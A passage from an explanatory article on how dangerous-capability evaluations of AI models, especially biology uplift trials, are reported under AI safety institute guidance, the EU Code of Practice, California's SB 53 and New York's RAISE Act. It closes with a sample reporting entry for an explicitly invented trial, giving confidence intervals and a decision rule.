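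Among the companion posts by network members, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's covers reporting in the most detail. It proposes that almost all evaluations include confidence intervals, and that evaluators state the test's purpose, the model's settings, known limitations and any conflicts of interest. For dangerous datasets, it suggests publishing how evaluators built and checked them instead of the contents. The UK AI Security Institute calls the post "a case for maximum transparency". The UK institute's earlier summary of the network's discussions reports agreement that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable, but none of this guidance binds developers.

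### What the law requires

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Duty to report evaluations | Power or intervals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a recognized way to comply with the EU's AI Act | Model report to the EU's AI Office | Implied at most, through requirements for validity and reproducibility |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Public summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Not required |
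| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's, after amendments | Not required |

The EU's rules come closest to a statistical standard. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that an appendix to the Code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A developer could hardly show that a trial's result is reproducible without saying how many people took part and how much their scores varied, so the AI Office could reasonably ask for both. The public may not see these figures, since signatories send the full report to the AI Office and can publish a summary. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the office held on how qualified and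 independent outside evaluators need to be.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they define and assess their capability thresholds. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They may remove material to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must describe what kind and why. A developer would find it difficult to justify removing the size of a control arm on those grounds.

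A developer could still comply with the duty to summarize by writing that a trial "found no significant uplift". California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A court would have to decide whether the developer's summary was misleading if the trial's confidence interval extended well past the company's own threshold.

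More rules may follow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans for outside assessment in the United States.

### A model entry for an uplift trial

The entry below reports an invented rerun of the trial of 40 beginners, this time with 200 people. The bar is still a gain of 20 points. The developer chose 100 people per arm because that gives about an 80% chance of an interval that ends below 20 if the true gain is 12 points, as measured in the smaller trial. The gain in the rerun is clearly real and also below the bar, so reporting only one of those facts would mislead.

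| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Question | Does the model give people without biology training serious help in planning difficult laboratory work? |
| Bar | An average gain of 20 points. This is the median estimate of ten outside specialists, whose answers ran from 12 to 30. |
| Registration | We lodged the bar, the primary outcome and the analysis plan with a government institute on 2 February, before recruiting. |
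| Decision rule | If the whole 95% interval is below 20, we treat the model as below the threshold. Otherwise we add safeguards. |
| Participants | 200 adults with no university biology, whom we recruited through public advertisements; 61% used a chatbot weekly. A computer assigned 100 to each arm. |
| Task | A written plan for a harmless project, over two eight-hour days |
| Treatment arm | Internet and the model (version of 20 January, safeguards off). The released version scored about the same on automated tests. |
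| Control arm | Internet, with AI tools and AI search summaries blocked |
| Training | Two hours on using AI, for both arms, before assignment |
| Scoring | 0 to 100. Two graders marked each plan without knowing its arm. Reliability was 0.78. |
| Average scores | 51 with the model and 41 without; standard deviation 20 in each arm |
| Difference | 10 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 15.6; p = 0.0005) |
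| Uplift ratio | 1.24 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.41). With this control arm, the highest possible ratio is 2.4. |
| Plans without a critical failure | 3 of 100 with the model and 1 of 100 without: a difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −3 to 8) |
| Highest scores | 93 with the model and 88 without |
| Early departures | Seven people with the model and nine without. We graded their unfinished plans and included them. |
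| Secret AI use | Four people in the control arm admitted it. Without them, the difference is 10.4 points. |
| Limits | The trial did not test hands-on work or trained users, and is too small to show whether the model greatly helps a rare few. |
| Conclusion | The model helps beginners, but by less than the bar. Three of the ten specialists would have set the bar at 15 points or lower, and by their standard the trial is inconclusive. |
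| Withheld details | The rubric, plans and conversations. The institute read them and confirmed the score range, the blind grading and the reported averages. |
| When we will repeat it | When a new model, given these participants' questions, avoids the mistakes that caused most of the critical failures |
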